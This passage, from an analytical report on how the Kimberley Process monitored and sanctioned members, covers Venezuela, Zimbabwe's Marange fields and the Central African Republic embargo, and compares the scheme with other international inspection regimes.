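- It would have to host a review mission before it could trade again.
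- The chair and working groups would help it draw up a plan to meet the scheme's standards.

Venezuela therefore gave up a right it hadn't used for more than three years. On a literal reading, it could still block other members' decisions. The same communiqué expressed satisfaction that every member had submitted an annual report and statistics for 2007. By that measure Venezuela was up to date when it left, even though almost nobody outside its government believed its diamonds were staying in the country.

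At the same Plenary, the members adopted guidelines for dealing with serious breaches, with steps ranging from closer statistical analysis to a suspension of trade. The next government to stop replying could therefore expect a known sequence. The guidelines did not include an agreed way to expel a member. Eight years later, in *The Lion that Didn’t Roar*, Davidson (2016) still considered one necessary, arguing that a regulator should try persuasion first but must be able to take harsher measures when persuasion fails.

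### "Mutual inclusiveness"

Little changed in the diamond fields. In early 2009 the state company that held the mining leases of five cooperatives near Santa Elena renewed all five for ten years. If the government had wanted to halt production there, it could have let them lapse. In May, investigators from Partnership Africa Canada found traders in Santa Elena still buying and selling for the illegal cross-border market. A month later, Venezuela's deputy ambassador told a Kimberley Process meeting in Namibia that production and exports had stopped.

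Namibia, which chaired the scheme that year, had already defended the arrangement in a public letter in March. It called the deal "yet another example of mutual inclusiveness inherent in the Scheme" and praised members for standing together, learning from one another and offering help. The underlying argument was reasonable, since a government that remains a member can accept advice, while an expelled one may never come back.

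Smillie replied that there had been hardly any substantive communication with Venezuela since 2008, and that the scheme had given it no help beyond a willingness to ignore the smuggling of its entire production. This is a strong objection, because help was the main advantage of self-suspension over expulsion. Expulsion probably wouldn't have stopped the smuggling either, since the stones already left without Venezuelan certificates. But the government would have lost its seat, and other members would not have had to treat an unchecked promise as compliance. Stopping the stones would have required better checks in Guyana and Brazil, whether Venezuela suspended itself or was expelled.

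### The way back

By the end of the two years, Venezuela had again fallen behind on its reporting. The November 2010 Plenary in Jerusalem noted that it had broken the New Delhi terms and had not submitted an annual report or some of its statistics (Kimberley Process (2010)). Brazil relayed a message on Venezuela's behalf. The members agreed to extend the self-suspension by a year, on condition that Venezuela submit its annual report for 2009. It isn't clear what Venezuela would have lost by refusing. The statistics and monitoring groups also discussed a proposal to study production and trade "surrounding Venezuela", which was a better source of evidence than the country's own figures.

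In November 2013 the Plenary in Johannesburg excused Venezuela for failing to meet terms agreed in Washington the year before, citing unforeseen circumstances. Kimberley Process (2013) records that members told the chair to state on the scheme's website that Venezuela could not trade in rough diamonds. Members had waited five years to order this notice, which customs officers might have needed. They repeated that Venezuela must host a review mission and show that it met the minimum standards before it could participate fully, and encouraged it to accept a technical visit first.

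Journalists found the old smuggling route still in use. IOL's *Smuggling mocks international pact* reports that traders toured illegal mines by river with scales and rucksacks of cash, and that the stones went to Guyana for false papers. InSight Crime's *Venezuela, South America's Illicit Diamond Hub* cites an estimate that Venezuela produced $30 million of diamonds a year. At 150,000 carats, that would be $200 a carat, well above Guyana's average export price in 2008, so either the estimate is too high or miners were producing more than Partnership Africa Canada had thought.

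In November 2016, members meeting in the United Arab Emirates agreed unanimously to readmit Venezuela, which promised to start issuing certificates again (Gupta, 2016, *Venezuela rejoins global anti-‘blood diamonds’ group*). The civil society coalition was boycotting the scheme that year, according to National Jeweler's *From Dubai, a Puzzling Press Release Follows KP Plenary* (2016). Partnership Africa Canada, which had done the most to document the smuggling, was one of the coalition's coordinators, so the members made the decision without it.

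## Zimbabwe, 2007 to 2011: clear findings without agreement to exclude

The reviewers who went to Venezuela in 2008 never saw a diamond field, but the team that went to Zimbabwe in 2009 did. It watched soldiers supervising illegal diggers and recommended suspending the country's trade. The other members accepted the team's main finding, which Zimbabwe admitted in writing, but did not suspend the country.

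Villagers found the diamonds in June 2006 at Chiadzwa, in the Marange district of eastern Zimbabwe. A British-registered company held the exploration rights, but the government cancelled them and police removed its staff. According to Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (2009), President Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, declared the fields open to anyone, and thousands of people came to dig. That November the government sent in police to stop the digging. Officers beat and killed miners, and some formed "syndicates", groups of diggers who worked under police protection and shared the proceeds.

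By October 2008 the Zimbabwean currency had collapsed and more than 35,000 people were digging or buying diamonds in Marange. On 27 October the army launched Operation Hakudzokwi ("No Return"). Human Rights Watch found that soldiers fired on miners and villagers over three weeks and killed more than 200 people. *Zimbabwe, Diamonds and the Wrong Side of History* (Partnership Africa Canada, 2009) includes two lower counts. A morgue in nearby Mutare received 107 bodies from Marange in the first twelve days of November, and a district official asked for land to bury 78 people killed in the fields. Both counts cover only bodies that reached the city, and a policewoman said that some of the dead were buried secretly, so a total above 200 is plausible.

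The army then set up syndicates of its own and forced villagers, including children, to dig without pay.

### What two review teams saw

The Kimberley Process sent teams to Zimbabwe before and after the killings.

| | Review visit, 2007 | Review mission, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 May to 2 June | 30 June to 4 July |
| Leader | Russia | Kpandel Fiya, Liberia's deputy minister of mines |
| Known checks at Marange | Helicopter flight | Inspection on the ground; interviews with victims and local representatives |
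| What the team saw | Two men running for cover; plants growing back over old pits | Soldiers overseeing illegal miners as they washed gravel; victims with scars from dog bites |
| Conclusion | Illegal digging was under control | Controls had failed, and parts of the government were involved in smuggling |

The 2007 team may have described that day correctly, since police had set up roadblocks and stepped up patrols earlier in the year. But a flight can't show who controls the people digging, so an empty field was poor evidence of honest control. A police officer told Human Rights Watch that special units cleared ordinary miners off the fields so that politicians and officers could bring in their own.

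The team had other warnings. Zimbabwe reported mining 1,046,025 carats in 2006 but exporting only 264,585. In March 2007 police arrested a senior official at Harare airport, allegedly with 10,700 carats, and the authorities included the case in a list they gave the team. Partnership Africa Canada later criticised other members for ignoring evidence of smuggling in the team's report. According to the European Commission (2007), the group itself had a seat on the team, so including a campaigner evidently didn't prevent a reassuring conclusion.

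That conclusion did some harm because it gave opponents of expelling Zimbabwe an argument. When Partnership Africa Canada and Global Witness called for the country's expulsion in December 2008, some governments replied that there was no proof of smuggling and that Zimbabwe had passed an inspection only 18 months earlier.

The ten-member mission in 2009 had much better access. Cecilia Gardner, who represented the World Diamond Council, said in JCK's *Report from Zimbabwe* that the government "cooperated completely" and that the team saw "an awful lot on the ground". But talking to the team may have been dangerous. Bernhard Esau, the Namibian official who chaired the scheme that year, later wrote to the Zimbabwean government about the safety of people who had met the reviewers, according to a US embassy cable published by The Insider.

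The mission's final report was confidential, but *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* (Golan, 2009) summarised it. The reviewers found that exporting a diamond involved at least five government agencies, yet the system failed to record everything that came out of Marange. They were consistently told that the stones left through Mozambique. Because government bodies took part in the smuggling, the team judged that it was "on the account of" Zimbabwe itself.

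Earlier research by Human Rights Watch supports these findings. The group also found army-run mining, forced labour and smuggling through Mozambique. Its researchers made two trips in February 2009 and interviewed more than 100 people, including soldiers, police officers, miners and medical staff. They finished before the mission arrived and didn't depend on the government to arrange meetings. The reviewers may have read the group's report, which came out that June, but they saw the soldiers and the gravel-washing for themselves.

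Zimbabwean officials denied the abuses. Obert Mpofu, the mines minister, told parliament that the police said diggers had murdered one another. But in March 2009 he had told police recruits that soldiers and police in Marange were resisting transfer because they were looting diamonds.

### How much was missing

Golan reported that the mission suspected smugglers of taking 59% of Zimbabwe's 2008 production. The evidence for that percentage is weaker than it looks, because some of the diamonds may have been in storage. The mission found gaps of 205,845 carats in 2007 and 470,084 in 2008. The 2007 gap is exactly the difference between the production and exports that Zimbabwe reported for that year, and the 2008 gap fits its export figure in the same way. A legal dispute had kept the River Ranch mine from exporting, and officials told the 2007 team that the mine's stones were in a locked safe.

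The gap could also understate the smuggling, because it leaves out stones that nobody recorded as production. Partnership Africa Canada asked the members to verify a stockpile of 1.34 million carats, but the production and export figures it printed show a gap of only about 1 million carats by the end of 2007.

Seized parcels were better evidence that diamonds from Marange were reaching other countries. Kimberley Process experts had described about 90% of the field's stones as coarse, dark, unlike diamonds from anywhere else, and worth $6 to $10 a carat. The rest were worth about $150 a carat, so a typical mixture would be worth $20 to $24 a carat. In October 2008, customs officers in Dubai found 53,500 carats on a Zimbabwean woman in transit and valued them at $1.2 million, or about $22 a carat. Partnership Africa Canada thought the stones in a photograph of the parcel plainly resembled Marange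 diamonds. Both the price and the appearance suggest that the stones came from Marange. The Emirates gave the Kimberley Process no information about the case, so other members couldn't use it to look for similar shipments.

### Smuggling broke the rules, killing did not

The smuggling and unrecorded production breached Zimbabwe's duty to control its diamonds. Military involvement in mining was part of the same failure, because the soldiers who were supposed to secure the fields were illegally supplying diamonds from them.

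Human Rights Watch also counted the state's purchases from unlicensed miners as a breach, and the disputed ownership of the fields as a possible one. These points are more debatable. The purchases broke Zimbabwean law, but the scheme only recommends that governments license miners.

The killings, rapes, beatings and forced labour were far graver but fell outside the definition of conflict diamonds. Human Rights Watch accepted this on a strict reading and asked the members to widen the definition. Smillie argued that the scheme's mandate already implicitly covered human rights, since the mission had discussed them and the members later called for the army to leave the fields. That call is weak evidence, because the soldiers' smuggling was reason enough for members to want them removed.

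This dispute made the debate more bitter, but the members didn't have to settle it before suspending Zimbabwe. The smuggling alone gave them grounds.

### The decision at Swakopmund

In early July 2009 the mission urged Zimbabwe to stop mining and exporting diamonds from Marange. Its interim report then recommended that members begin suspending all of Zimbabwe's trade in rough diamonds for at least six months, according to Mail & Guardian's *Zim set to face ban on trading in diamonds* (2009). The final report, which members received in November, was less direct. It called on Zimbabwe to admit its non-compliance and suspend itself, and advised the Participation Committee to consider a range of measures, including a six-month suspension. Smillie called the findings clear and the recommendations vague, and wrote that the mission had become the subject of "political manipulation".

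Campaigners wanted Zimbabwe suspended. Before the Plenary, Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness said that suspension alone would not be enough and that members must also "engage closely with Zimbabwe" on reform. In April, the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, which represents diamond exchanges, had already told its members not to trade in Marange stones.

South Africa and other neighbouring countries strongly supported Zimbabwe, according to Smillie. Partnership Africa Canada accused South Africa of shielding Mugabe. Some governments had objected earlier that the Kimberley Process was not a human rights organisation. Esau argued against suspension in March 2009, saying it would worsen Zimbabwe's problems without keeping Marange diamonds out of the legal trade.

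Esau was partly right, since smugglers didn't need Zimbabwean certificates. But Zimbabwe, unlike Venezuela, was still exporting officially and had earned $26.7 million from diamonds in 2008, so suspension would have cost it some revenue. It would also have hurt Murowa, a private mine that was following the rules, according to International Crisis Group. That was a good reason to restrict only Marange, but it doesn't explain why the restrictions needed Zimbabwe's agreement.

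The Plenary met in Swakopmund, Namibia, from 2 to 5 November. In the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision*, members agreed that there were "credible indications of significant non-compliance". They then adopted a Joint Work Plan with the Zimbabwean government instead of suspending it. Its main terms were:

- A monitor, acceptable to both Zimbabwe and the Kimberley Process, would examine and certify every shipment from Marange before export.
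- The monitor would have unhindered access and inspect the relevant sites at least once a month, or when Zimbabwe issued an invitation.
- An independent auditor would work out by 1 March 2010 what had happened to the diamonds mined since 2007.
- A review mission would return by March 2010.
- The army would leave in phases, as investors moved in and set up their own security.

The plan barred Marange from exporting anything without the monitor's approval, and *Reap What You Sow* (2012) describes the arrangement as an embargo. The audit was a sensible response to the uncertainty about missing stones. But the plan set no date for the army's withdrawal, included nothing about investigating the killings, and did not provide for automatic suspension if Zimbabwe missed a deadline. Instead, members would review progress at their next meetings, where they would again need consensus to act.

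### The monitor and the supervised exports

Zimbabwe rejected the first candidate for monitor, a British diamond trader, according to Global Policy Forum. The job went to Abbey Chikane, the South African who had led the mission to Brazzaville in 2004. He was to check whether diamonds were fit for export, and critics said his terms of reference gave him no power to stop abuses in the fields. Smillie complained that the terms omitted almost every controversial subject. A monitor could therefore approve a parcel from a properly fenced mine while soldiers ran illegal digging beside it.

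In June 2010 Chikane reported that Zimbabwe had met the minimum requirements and could resume exports. The report relied on evidence from the government and investors and on Chikane's own inspections. According to Mines and Communities (2010), it also cautioned against removing the army in case small-scale miners returned. That was a practical concern, but the previous mission had linked the army to smuggling. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, published the same month, found that killings had abated but that the armed forces still controlled most of the fields. Global Witness (2010) said that Chikane's report contradicted its own information.

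Members meeting in Tel Aviv that June couldn't agree on whether to allow exports. In July, a compromise reached in St Petersburg allowed Zimbabwe to hold two supervised sales, and another review mission went to the country in August. A draft press release from that mission, which briefly appeared online, reported much less smuggling and illegal mining and no evidence of recent abuses. Golan reported that some members of the team had objected to the draft. One participant told the trade publication JCK that the results showed "the pressure exerted on Zimbabwe has worked". JCK's *Notice the difference* also described tensions on the team and noted that the team had hardly looked at where the diamond money went.

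The improvement was probably real, since Human Rights Watch had also found fewer killings. Its cause is less clear. The threat of lost exports may have helped, but by then the army had also already driven out most of the independent diggers.

### Consensus works in both directions

In November 2009, the consensus rule helped Zimbabwe's supporters. The work plan partly reversed this by requiring special approval for Marange diamonds. Governments that distrusted Zimbabwe could not expel it, but they could now hold up its Marange exports by refusing to agree on new terms.

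The Zimbabwean government grew impatient, and Mugabe threatened to leave the Kimberley Process. In November 2010, Global Witness (2010) warned that Chikane had reportedly returned to certify more diamonds without the scheme's authorisation. India and the United Arab Emirates had bought most of the earlier exports, so a ban would have depended heavily on two governments whose traders wanted the diamonds.

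The Democratic Republic of the Congo chaired the scheme in 2011. At a meeting in Kinshasa that June, the chair endorsed the sale of Marange diamonds even though members had not reached consensus, and campaigners walked out on 23 June, according to Davidson. The United States and the European Union did not accept the decision as binding. In 2004, a chair had removed the Republic of Congo without a Plenary vote. The 2011 chair tried to let diamonds back into the trade in much the same way, but the chair's notice couldn't settle the matter because governments with large diamond markets openly disagreed.

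The members finally agreed at the Kinshasa Plenary on 1 November 2011 to let two companies, Marange Resources and Mbada Diamonds, export at once. Other mines in Marange could follow after monitors had checked them. No government blocked the decision. Zimbabwe had remained a member throughout, and it could now lawfully sell diamonds from the fields where the army had killed people three years earlier.

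Global Witness left the Kimberley Process that December, though other campaign groups stayed. It had worked inside the scheme from the start but no longer believed the scheme could assure buyers that their diamonds were free of violence. It cited the failures over Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela as well as the decision on Zimbabwe. Its departure drew attention to the problem, but the scheme lost one of its best investigators.

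### Was the compromise worth it?

The best argument for the compromise was that it preserved inspectors' access to the diamond fields. If members had expelled Zimbabwe, the government could have turned away the monitor and sold diamonds to anyone willing to ignore the ban. Under the work plan, the government had to fence mines, keep better records and accept further visits. Campaigners had asked members to suspend Zimbabwe while continuing to work with it, but they couldn't guarantee that Zimbabwe would keep cooperating once it lost its exports.

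Zimbabwe also badly needed the income. The central bank governor had estimated that Marange could earn $1.2 billion a year, which was probably far too high. International Crisis Group put production at six million carats a year, which would be worth only about $120 million to $145 million at the prices in the experts' description. Even that would have been substantial for a country that had earned only $1.75 billion a year from all its merchandise exports.

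Ordinary Zimbabweans would benefit only if the diamond money reached the treasury. Global Witness' *Return of the blood diamond* (2010) reported that ZANU-PF's political and military elite was trying to capture the wealth through opaque joint ventures. The monitor checked diamonds, not company accounts, so the supervised exports offered little protection against this. Years later, Global Witness' *An Inside Job* concluded that international demand had given Zimbabwe's diamonds a market without encouraging reform.

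Secrecy was another problem. On 2 December 2009 Martin Rapaport, a prominent diamond trader who had helped to create the Kimberley Process, wrote to the president of the World Diamond Council about the mission's report. The council had taken part in the mission, and Rapaport accused it of using confidentiality "as an excuse to cover up severe human rights violations". He complained that dealers didn't know some Marange diamonds had already left Zimbabwe with valid certificates. The press had published the main findings by then, but a dealer who relied on official notices would have had no warning, and the council could have given one.

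Governments also kept the matter out of their formal statements. Smillie recounts that Zimbabwe insisted on removing its name from the 2009 United Nations resolution on the Kimberley Process, and that China had references to human rights taken out. Switzerland, Sweden, Canada and the United States challenged the official account in the debate, but the resolution passed without mentioning Zimbabwe.

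A better review in 2007 might have made members pay attention to Marange before the army moved in. By November 2009, however, more evidence would hardly have helped the case for exclusion. The reviewers had seen the soldiers at work, Zimbabwe had acknowledged its non-compliance in a letter, and the Plenary had endorsed the finding. Zimbabwe and its allies could still block suspension by objecting, so the members would have needed a different decision rule to exclude Zimbabwe.

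## Central African Republic, 2013 to 2024: monitoring a member after exclusion

Kimberley Process members suspended the Central African Republic eighteen months after they let Marange diamonds back onto the market, and no government objected. Séléka, a rebel coalition, had captured the capital, Bangui, in March 2013, and its leader, Michel Djotodia, had made himself president. Official controls then collapsed and rebels held mining areas, according to *Kimberley Process may ban diamond exports from Central African Republic*.

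On 23 May 2013 the members stopped all the country's trade in rough diamonds, deciding in writing without waiting for a Plenary. The chair's notice, *Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic* (Kimberley Process, 2013), lists 19 Participants that had sent their support, including Russia, India, the United States and South Africa. JCK reported that the diamonds met the traditional definition of conflict diamonds because rebels were leading the violence.

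The definition fit less well than that suggests. In 2003, after another rebel leader, François Bozizé, seized power, the members had lifted a two-month suspension of the same country because a president's diamonds no longer counted as rebel diamonds. Beevor (2024), in *A blunt tool for a delicate task*, a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), notes that Djotodia's coup raised the same problem. But the members also had a second reason to act, which AWDC's *Kimberley Process Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic (Temporary Suspension)* explained. The country could no longer meet the minimum requirements, and the fighting made extra checks unfeasible.

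Politics also made suspension easier. Bozizé, who had spent years denying that conflict diamonds were a problem and trying to avoid suspension, had lost power. The country had exported only 365,917 carats in 2012, well under 1% of world output, so other members had far less to lose than they did over Marange.

### Looking for the stones elsewhere

A suspended country sends no certified parcels, so the members had to look for its diamonds in parcels from other countries. When they met in Shanghai in June 2014, they knew that people were still mining in the Central African Republic and that some of the stones had turned up in international shipments. In the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014), they asked importing governments to photograph suspicious parcels and asked trading centres to seize the country's stones. Experts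 who had been studying Ivorian diamonds were to work out how to recognise Central African ones.

Belgian authorities seized some diamonds in Antwerp from a company called Kardiam. The certificates listed the Democratic Republic of the Congo as the origin, and the stones had come through Dubai. Investigators believed that associates of Badica, Kardiam's sister company in Bangui, had bought them in areas that Séléka controlled. The United Nations sanctioned both companies in August 2015. Former UN investigators told Beevor that other companies had also bought from armed groups, but that the evidence was strong enough only in the Badica case.

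Such seizures were rare. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance* (2025), by the Antwerp research group IPIS and several campaign organisations, says the scheme had stopped only a handful of shipments from the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of carats had got through.

### Zones that could export

By 2015 Djotodia had gone and a transitional government was in office. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015) allowed exports to restart from "compliant zones", each of them a sub-prefecture, or local district. The Kimberley Process' *Operational Framework for Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* set four criteria for a zone:

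- The government had enough control, through its local administration, mining officials, police and anti-fraud unit.
- There was no evidence that armed groups were systematically undermining controls on diamonds.
- People and goods could move freely.
- The government had put the required monitoring in place.

A committee of officials, local traders and local civil society proposed each zone. A Kimberley Process monitoring team, with members from governments, industry and civil society, then confirmed the zone or gave reasons for refusing. The zone stayed closed until both bodies agreed, and either could close it again on its own. This reversed the default at Swakopmund, where disagreement had kept Zimbabwe in the trade.

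In an approved zone, officials were to check special sales slips and photograph all the diamonds. The anti-fraud unit would then escort the diamonds to Bangui in tamper-resistant bags. Buying houses could still buy stones from closed zones but had to store them separately and could not export them. Once a month the monitoring team was to examine the parcels awaiting export and compare them with the area's "footprint", its usual mix of sizes and qualities. The team was also to hold a monthly conference call.

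Berberati became the first approved zone in April 2016 (Diamond World, 2016). Members of the team visited Boda, Carnot and Nola before approving them that August (National Jeweler, *Diamond Exports to Resume from 3 More Areas of CAR*, 2016). By 2019 there were eight zones, all in the south-west. Another 16 sub-prefectures were still under restrictions in early 2024 (JewelleryNet).

### A team that couldn't keep up

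According to JCK, the team was supposed to clear a parcel within two weeks, a deadline it later cut to one week. But Beevor found that parcels sometimes waited one to three months because the team was short of resources and had trouble with logistics.

These delays hurt the legal diamond trade because buyers finance the mining. A miner may dig for months without finding a diamond, so a buyer pays for food and equipment in advance and recovers the money when the stones sell. Buyers whose money was tied up in a parcel in Bangui had less to lend, and they began to sell only some of their diamonds legally. A smuggler who hadn't financed the digging could offer the miner a better price.

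In November 2019 the members stopped requiring advance approval, so the government could certify parcels from the eight zones as it wished. The team would check photographs after the diamonds had left. The World Diamond Council's *Steps you need to take due to the restructuring by Kimberley Process* described the arrangement as a one-year trial. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition supported the change, hoping it would bring more diamonds into the legal trade, and asked the government to strengthen its own controls in return (*KP CSC Closing Speech*, 2019).

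A former member of the monitoring team told Beevor that the new checks were extremely ineffective. The photographs were often poor and arrived months late, after dealers had dispersed the stones. The former member also suspected that smugglers knew the footprint and assembled parcels to match it. The trial nevertheless remained in force until 2024.

The members had also announced a review mission in 2019 but postponed it for security reasons. Plans to add zones stalled too. The UN Panel of Experts (2023), which investigates breaches of UN sanctions on the country, found that armed groups still disturbed the proposed areas, though not systematically. Free movement was harder to establish, partly because government forces were extorting money. A district could therefore fail the test because of the state's own soldiers, even though the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds does not cover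 them.

### What left legally, and what didn't

Official exports were 350,000 to 420,000 carats a year in the eight years before the suspension, according to *Illicit diamond flows CAR* (Verbruggen, 2022). They then stopped for three years and have never fully recovered. The table combines figures from Beevor, LandLinks (a US aid project's website) and the UN Panel of Experts' *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745 (2024)* (2025).

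| Period | Official exports (carats) | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 365,917 | Full member |
| June 2013 to May 2016 | None | Full suspension |
| 2016 | 10,653 | First zones open |
| 2018 | 11,526 | Approval before export |
| 2020 | 50,410 | Checks after export |
| 2022 | 115,607 | Checks after export |
| 2024, to mid-December | 112,807 | Restrictions lifted in November |

The rise after 2019 suggests that faster exports did bring some trade back, although Verbruggen also credits a new buying house.

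Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. In late 2014 the UN Panel estimated that 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, had been smuggled out. Gridneff, writing for Bloomberg News, gives this as the total since the ban began, while *Blood diamonds still at Central African mining sector's heart* gives it as the figure for 2014 alone. Either way, it is less than half of what the country would normally have exported over the same period. Mining may have slumped during the fighting, traders may have been storing diamonds, or the estimate may have been too low.

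The US Geological Survey estimated that the country mined 330,000 carats in 2017, about half of them in the five zones then approved. Legal exports in 2018 equaled only 3.5% of the 2017 total. LandLinks concluded that smugglers had taken the rest, though some stones may have been in storage. Even if every legal export came from the approved zones, as the rules required, those zones were legally exporting only about 7% of their production, so approving a zone had not been enough to bring most of its diamonds back into legal trade.

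Beevor cites estimates that smugglers took diamonds worth $183 million to $240 million out of the country from 2016 to 2020. At the price implied by the Panel's 2014 figures, about $171 a carat, that would be roughly 215,000 to 280,000 carats a year. That is somewhat below the gap LandLinks found, but of the same order of magnitude.

The highest smuggling estimate is probably too high for diamonds. In late 2024, people the UN Panel interviewed, including government officials, said that as much as 90% of the country's gold and diamonds might be leaving illegally. If so, official exports of 112,807 carats would imply diamond production of more than 1.1 million carats, over three times the 2017 estimate of about 330,000. If production was still near the 2017 level, smugglers were taking roughly two-thirds of it. That share is still well above the estimates for the period before the suspension,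 which range from about 10% to 40%.

### Readmission in 2024

Russia first put lifting the embargo on the agenda when it chaired the scheme in 2020 and 2021, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*. The United Arab Emirates pushed much harder after it took the chair in 2024. Ahmed Bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme for the Emirates, visited the Central African Republic that February to argue that a review mission was feasible. He also ran Dubai's commodities free zone, and Dubai had been receiving the Central African Republic's official exports since 2016, so the Emirates had a commercial interest in the outcome.

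The mission finally took place from 9 to 15 September 2024. It visited important diamond areas but could not see all 24 sub-prefectures in a week. The UN Panel reported that the government's anti-fraud unit could not operate in several artisanal mining areas, including Bria in the east, because of armed groups or military operations. On 23 September, eight days after the mission ended, rebels attacked state forces in the eastern diamond town of Sam Ouandja, looted their weapons and withdrew.

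There were also good reasons to reconsider the embargo. The Panel found that armed groups had lost much of their control over mines since 2021, when the army and its Russian and Rwandan allies drove them back. Gold and diamond dealers in Garoua Boulaï, a smuggling centre just inside Cameroon, said they had received far fewer goods from the Central African Republic over the previous two years.

The Plenary in Dubai lifted the remaining restrictions that November. The members opened the whole country, rather than starting with the safer districts as they had in 2016, and required only that the government report on its progress at two meetings in 2025. Bria would probably have failed the 2015 criteria, since the anti-fraud unit couldn't work there. IPIS, which belongs to the Civil Society Coalition, described the debate as largely political and said that members paid little attention to reports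 of insecurity from the UN and campaigners.

The Coalition's coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, called lifting the embargo "the right decision" in the official statement (Kimberley Process, 2024). Campaigners objected that the members had no plan for what to do after the embargo ended.

Reports since then give little reason to think that controls have caught up. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745 (2024)* (June 2025) found that armed groups and criminal networks were still trafficking gold and diamonds, and the Panel remained worried about poor traceability. *Captured Riches* (Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan, 2025) describes a 177-carat diamond that the authorities showed off soon after the ban ended and that disappeared in January 2025. A licensed South African trader had agreed to pay $5 million for it, but the deal collapsed after the local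 head of Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, intervened. Nobody has found a record of a legal export. *Malicious markets* (Dukhan and De Koning, 2026), published by GI-TOC in June 2026, maps a "violent criminal ecosystem" in the country.

Under a mining code the government adopted in August 2024, collectors and cooperatives must sell to a single state company from 2026. Officials say this will make stones easier to trace, and it may help near Bangui. But a former UN investigator told Beevor that many of the richest fields are minutes from a border and hours or days from the capital, and recommended opening export offices in border towns instead.

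### Did the embargo make things worse?

In November 2025 the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition told the Plenary that embargoes without strong accompanying measures "fuel smuggling and violence instead of stopping them". The evidence for the claim about smuggling is fairly good. The share of diamonds leaving the country illegally rose after 2013 and stayed high even in districts that could export again. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, based on interviews with miners, traders and officials, found that the embargo often hurt miners more than armed groups.

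The embargo's effects are harder to separate from those of the war. Militias drove many Muslim diamond buyers into Cameroon, and their departure would have wrecked the legal trade even without an embargo. Many miners switched to gold, which the Kimberley Process doesn't cover and which became a growing source of money for armed groups. IPIS links that shift to falling diamond prices and a worsening economy as well as to the lack of sanctions on gold. The claim about violence is weaker still, because armed groups made money from roadblocks, where they taxed traders regardless of what they carried, and so would have had an income with or without a diamond ban.

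The case for suspending the country is strongest for 2013, when Séléka commanders were taking over the diamond trade and their leader was president. Beevor recounts that one commander seized a buying house and forced miners to sell stones at a fraction of their value. If the members had done nothing, a rebel government could have issued genuine certificates for rebel diamonds and sold the stones openly at full price. The suspension prevented that and also lowered the price of Central African stones, so armed groups presumably earned less from each one, although miners did too.

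Rebel diamonds that could not get Central African certificates still entered certified trade. The stones that Belgium seized already had Congolese certificates. Dealers could also hide smuggled stones in parcels of mixed origin. Such parcels made up 65% of the world's rough diamond trade by value in the first half of 2023, according to the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Civil Society opening statement at the 2023 Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting* (2023). Most of them may have been legal.

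Exclusion also deprived the members of much of their information. Before 2013, most of the country's diamonds appeared in official export records, but in 2018 only a few per cent did. The monitoring team could learn very little about the rest by examining those parcels, so the members had to rely on geologists' estimates and UN investigators to judge whether the embargo was working.

That loss of information makes current exports harder to judge. A sudden jump in exports exposed the false certificates in Guinea, but IPIS points out that a jump here could mean miners are selling legally again. It could equally mean smugglers are bringing in foreign stones, including Russian ones under sanctions, and exporting them as Central African. The 2017 production estimate gives members a rough ceiling of 330,000 carats a year. With official exports at about 113,000, smugglers could add some 200,000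 carats of foreign diamonds before the total looked suspicious.

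## Where the cases broke down, and how stronger inspection regimes differ

Monitoring works only if five steps succeed: someone notices a problem, reviewers get into the country, they find out what is happening, the members act on the findings, and that action improves controls or keeps the diamonds out of the trade. The five country cases went wrong at different steps.

| Case | Warning | Access | Finding | Decision | Effect |
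|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo, 2004 | Held | Held | Held | Held | Partly held: some trade moved to Lebanon |
| Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, 2005–07 | Held | Held | Failed: UN experts found what the review missed | Held | Partly held: Ghana tightened controls, but Ivorian stones went through Mali |
| Venezuela, 2005–16 | Held | Failed: one visit, on the host's terms | Failed | Failed: the country suspended itself and kept its seat | Failed |
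| Zimbabwe, 2007–11 | Partly held: members ignored early signs | Held | Failed in 2007, held in 2009 | Partly held: export limits but no suspension | Partly held: fewer killings, but soldiers stayed in the fields |
| Central African Republic, 2013–24 | Held | Partly held: safer districts only | Partly held | Held | Partly held: no open sales of rebel stones, but more smuggling |

Warnings were the most reliable step, although many came from campaigners and UN investigators. But these cases are known because somebody raised the alarm, so they can't be used to estimate how often problems went unreported. No case fully achieved the intended effect, even when every earlier step had worked.

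The members' decisions did not closely follow the strength of the evidence. They knew more about Zimbabwe in 2009 than about Ghana in 2006, yet within months Ghana had to accept outside inspection of all its exports. Better inspection could have helped with Ghana, Venezuela and the first visit to Zimbabwe, but it would not have got Zimbabwe suspended.

### Three other regimes

Other international bodies have had to solve the same problems. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel and audits how governments apply them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, evaluates national controls on money laundering.

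| | Kimberley Process | Chemical weapons | Aviation security (2002 plan) | Money laundering (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Experts from members, industry and campaign groups | The organisation's own inspectors | ICAO's own experts | Experts from other member governments |
| How regularly | Every five years on paper, by invitation | 200 industry inspections in 2025 | Regular audits of every member, with its permission | Yearly questionnaire; visits to each member in turn |
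| Who learns the result | Members and Observers | All members, for challenge inspections | Other members | Everyone, for countries on the public list |
| What can follow | Loss of trade, if no member objects | Loss of voting rights, by a two-thirds vote | Help with correcting faults | Public listing; suspension of membership |

The last two columns rely on a 2002 account that Smillie based mostly on the bodies' own publications and did not verify. They are good evidence of what governments had agreed to accept, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

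### Getting inspectors in

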